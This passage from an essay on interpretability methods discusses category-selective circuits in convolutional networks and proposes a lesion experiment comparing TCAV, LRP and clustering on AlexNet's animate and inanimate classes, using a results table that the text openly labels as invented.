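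On average, the circuits kept about 93% of the weights in the first layer and 5.2% in the sixth. In the sixth layer, the median connection appeared in only three of the 1,000 circuits. When Andrade and colleagues pooled the circuits of all animate classes and those of all inanimate classes, the two pools became more separate through the early convolutional layers. In the later fully connected layers, many connections served either animate or inanimate classes almost exclusively.

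Some of that separation would arise by chance. If 400 of the 1,000 classes are animate, three classes picked at random will all be animate or all be inanimate 28% of the time (0.4³ + 0.6³). A connection that appears in a single circuit always looks exclusive. One could estimate how much of the separation is due to chance by dividing the classes into two random groups of 400 and 600 and counting the exclusive connections again.

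A connection can also appear only in circuits for animate classes without having much to do with animacy. If it appears only in the circuits for beagles, poodles and terriers, it may respond to fur. A connection that also appears in the circuits for lizards, crabs and parrots would be a much better candidate for an animate route.

The finding weakens the general idea that selectivity spread over many layers can't be traced from an intact network. It also suggests that the inanimate category does have a distinctive location, in the fully connected layers. But Andrade and colleagues identified connections that suffice for recognition, whereas Suresh and Carter removed units and measured the harm. Andrade and colleagues don't report removing either route, and they didn't use TCAV.

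Verosky and Cheung (2024), in *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*, found yet another pattern across layers in two versions of ResNet-50. They used grey images of animals and objects, matched the two categories for overall shape (round or elongated), and controlled low-level properties such as brightness. Animal-selective representations appeared in early layers and remained stable, while object-selective ones appeared late. The study measured what the layers encode, not what the networks depend on, so lesions could show a different pattern.

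### Setting up a fair test

Testing the 2020 claim requires scores and lesions from the same network. The first decision is what the scores should explain. One can build an output for each super-category from the existing logits:

inanimate output = log(sum of e^logit over the inanimate classes)

animate output = log(sum of e^logit over the animate classes)

Suppose that two inanimate classes have logits of 5 and 3, and two animate classes have logits of 4 and 1. The inanimate output is then 5.13 and the animate output is 4.05. Their difference, 1.08, is the log odds introduced earlier and corresponds to a 75% probability that the image shows something inanimate. Both methods can start from this difference. Recomputing the scores with the difference between the mean logits would also be useful, because a method might fail with one difference and succeed with the other.

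Some classes, such as seat belts and cradles, don't fit clearly into either super-category because their photographs often show people. Excluding these classes before seeing any results would make the two super-categories more distinct.

The images need to be split into three separate sets. The first supplies the activations for clustering, the CAVs and the relevances, the second is for choosing k and any other settings, and the third is only for measuring the damage. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a split of 10, 10 and 30 would leave 18,000 test images for 600 inanimate classes. It would also help to keep some kinds of object out of the first two sets. If units chosen with furniture and tools also matter for vehicles and musical instruments, they probably support more than a few particular classes.

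Each unit's LRP score is its relevance under the basic rule, averaged over the inanimate images. Its TCAV score is its average share of the sensitivity on the same images. The CAV for this score is pattern-based, compares inanimate with animate images, and isn't rescaled. The test should also include a version with classifier-based CAVs.

All the lesions should be the same size. If the cluster contains 5,000 units, each method's lesion should contain its 5,000 top-ranked units. It makes sense to test each method in two ways. In one version, its top-ranked units can come from anywhere in the network. In the other, its lesion has the same number of units in each layer as the cluster, which tests whether the method can identify the right units when the number in each layer is given.

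A control group of 5,000 units drawn at random from the whole of AlexNet would include about 3,600 from the first two layers and only about 60 from fc6 and fc7. Each unit in the cluster should therefore be matched with a random unit from the same layer that has a similar average activation. If the groups chosen by LRP and TCAV differ from the cluster in their layers or activity levels, they need their own matched controls.

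The cluster has another advantage: it was chosen as the most selective after comparing the effects of removing many clusters, while TCAV and LRP each select units only once, from the intact network. To measure how much this search contributes, one can draw as many random groups of units as there were clusters, choose the most selective group on the second set of images, and test it on the third.

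The damage is the drop in sensitivity for each super-category, counting any label from the right super-category as correct. One should also record how often the network names the exact class, to detect a network that gives every image the same label. If a lesion is selective for inanimate objects, the share of exact labels for animals should stay about the same.

### What the results would mean

The target here is the inanimate category, since that is the one on which Suresh and Carter based their conclusion. The following figures are invented. They assume that the intact network has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both super-categories:

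| Units removed | Drop for inanimate (target) | Drop for animate (non-target) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Top units by LRP | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Top units by TCAV | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Matched random units | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Without the cluster, the network would recognise 30% of inanimate images and 87% of animate ones. The units LRP identifies would produce about three quarters of the cluster's selective effect (0.43/0.57), so the function would not have escaped LRP.

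Disabling TCAV's units would do more damage than disabling random ones, but to both categories. If the difference between the two drops varied among random groups with a standard deviation of 0.02, TCAV's difference of 0.05 probably wouldn't be due to chance, but it would be only about 9% of the cluster's difference. This result wouldn't be very surprising, since Hayne and colleagues found many units that reveal a class but contribute little to recognizing it.

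These figures would support the 2020 claim for the version of TCAV that produced them. They wouldn't show that TCAV can't find the function, because another kind of CAV or another output might do better. If even one reasonable version of TCAV, fixed before the final test, gave drops of around 0.60 and 0.10, then TCAV can identify this function and the claim is wrong about it.

The two ways of choosing layers could give different answers. For example, TCAV might score 0.20 and 0.15 when its units can come from any layer, but 0.58 and 0.10 when the number from each layer matches the cluster's. TCAV would then find the right units within a layer and fail only to get the number per layer right. That would confirm a narrower claim than Suresh and Carter's, and a user could work around the problem by trying different numbers of units per layer.

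LRP might also fail. If the units it identified caused drops of only 0.10 and 0.08, the likely cause would be the gradient that both methods share. Recalculating the scores with integrated gradients would help check this. A large improvement would mean that the methods had missed the function because units compensate for each other, not because the function was spread across layers.

The cluster's selectivity could also fail to hold up on new images. Its drops might be 0.30 and 0.25, or the best of the random groups might be just as selective. There would then be no special selectivity for TCAV to miss, and the 2020 claim would lose its main example.

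Removing TCAV's units might cause similar damage to removing the cluster, even if the two sets have few units in common. TCAV would then have found units that the network needs for recognising inanimate objects, but mostly not the ones that clustering found. Whether anything escaped TCAV would depend on whether the user wanted only to find out whether AlexNet has such a function or to list every unit involved in it.

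Repeating the whole test with animate images as the target would show whether Suresh and Carter were right about the cause. They found that the middle layers mattered more for animate images, so TCAV should find the units for those images more easily. If TCAV finds the animate units but misses the inanimate ones, the spread of selective functions across layers is a good explanation for the failure. If it misses both, that explanation is probably wrong, even if TCAV really does fail. The comparison should include several copies of AlexNet trained from different random starting points, because the layers that matter may vary between copies.
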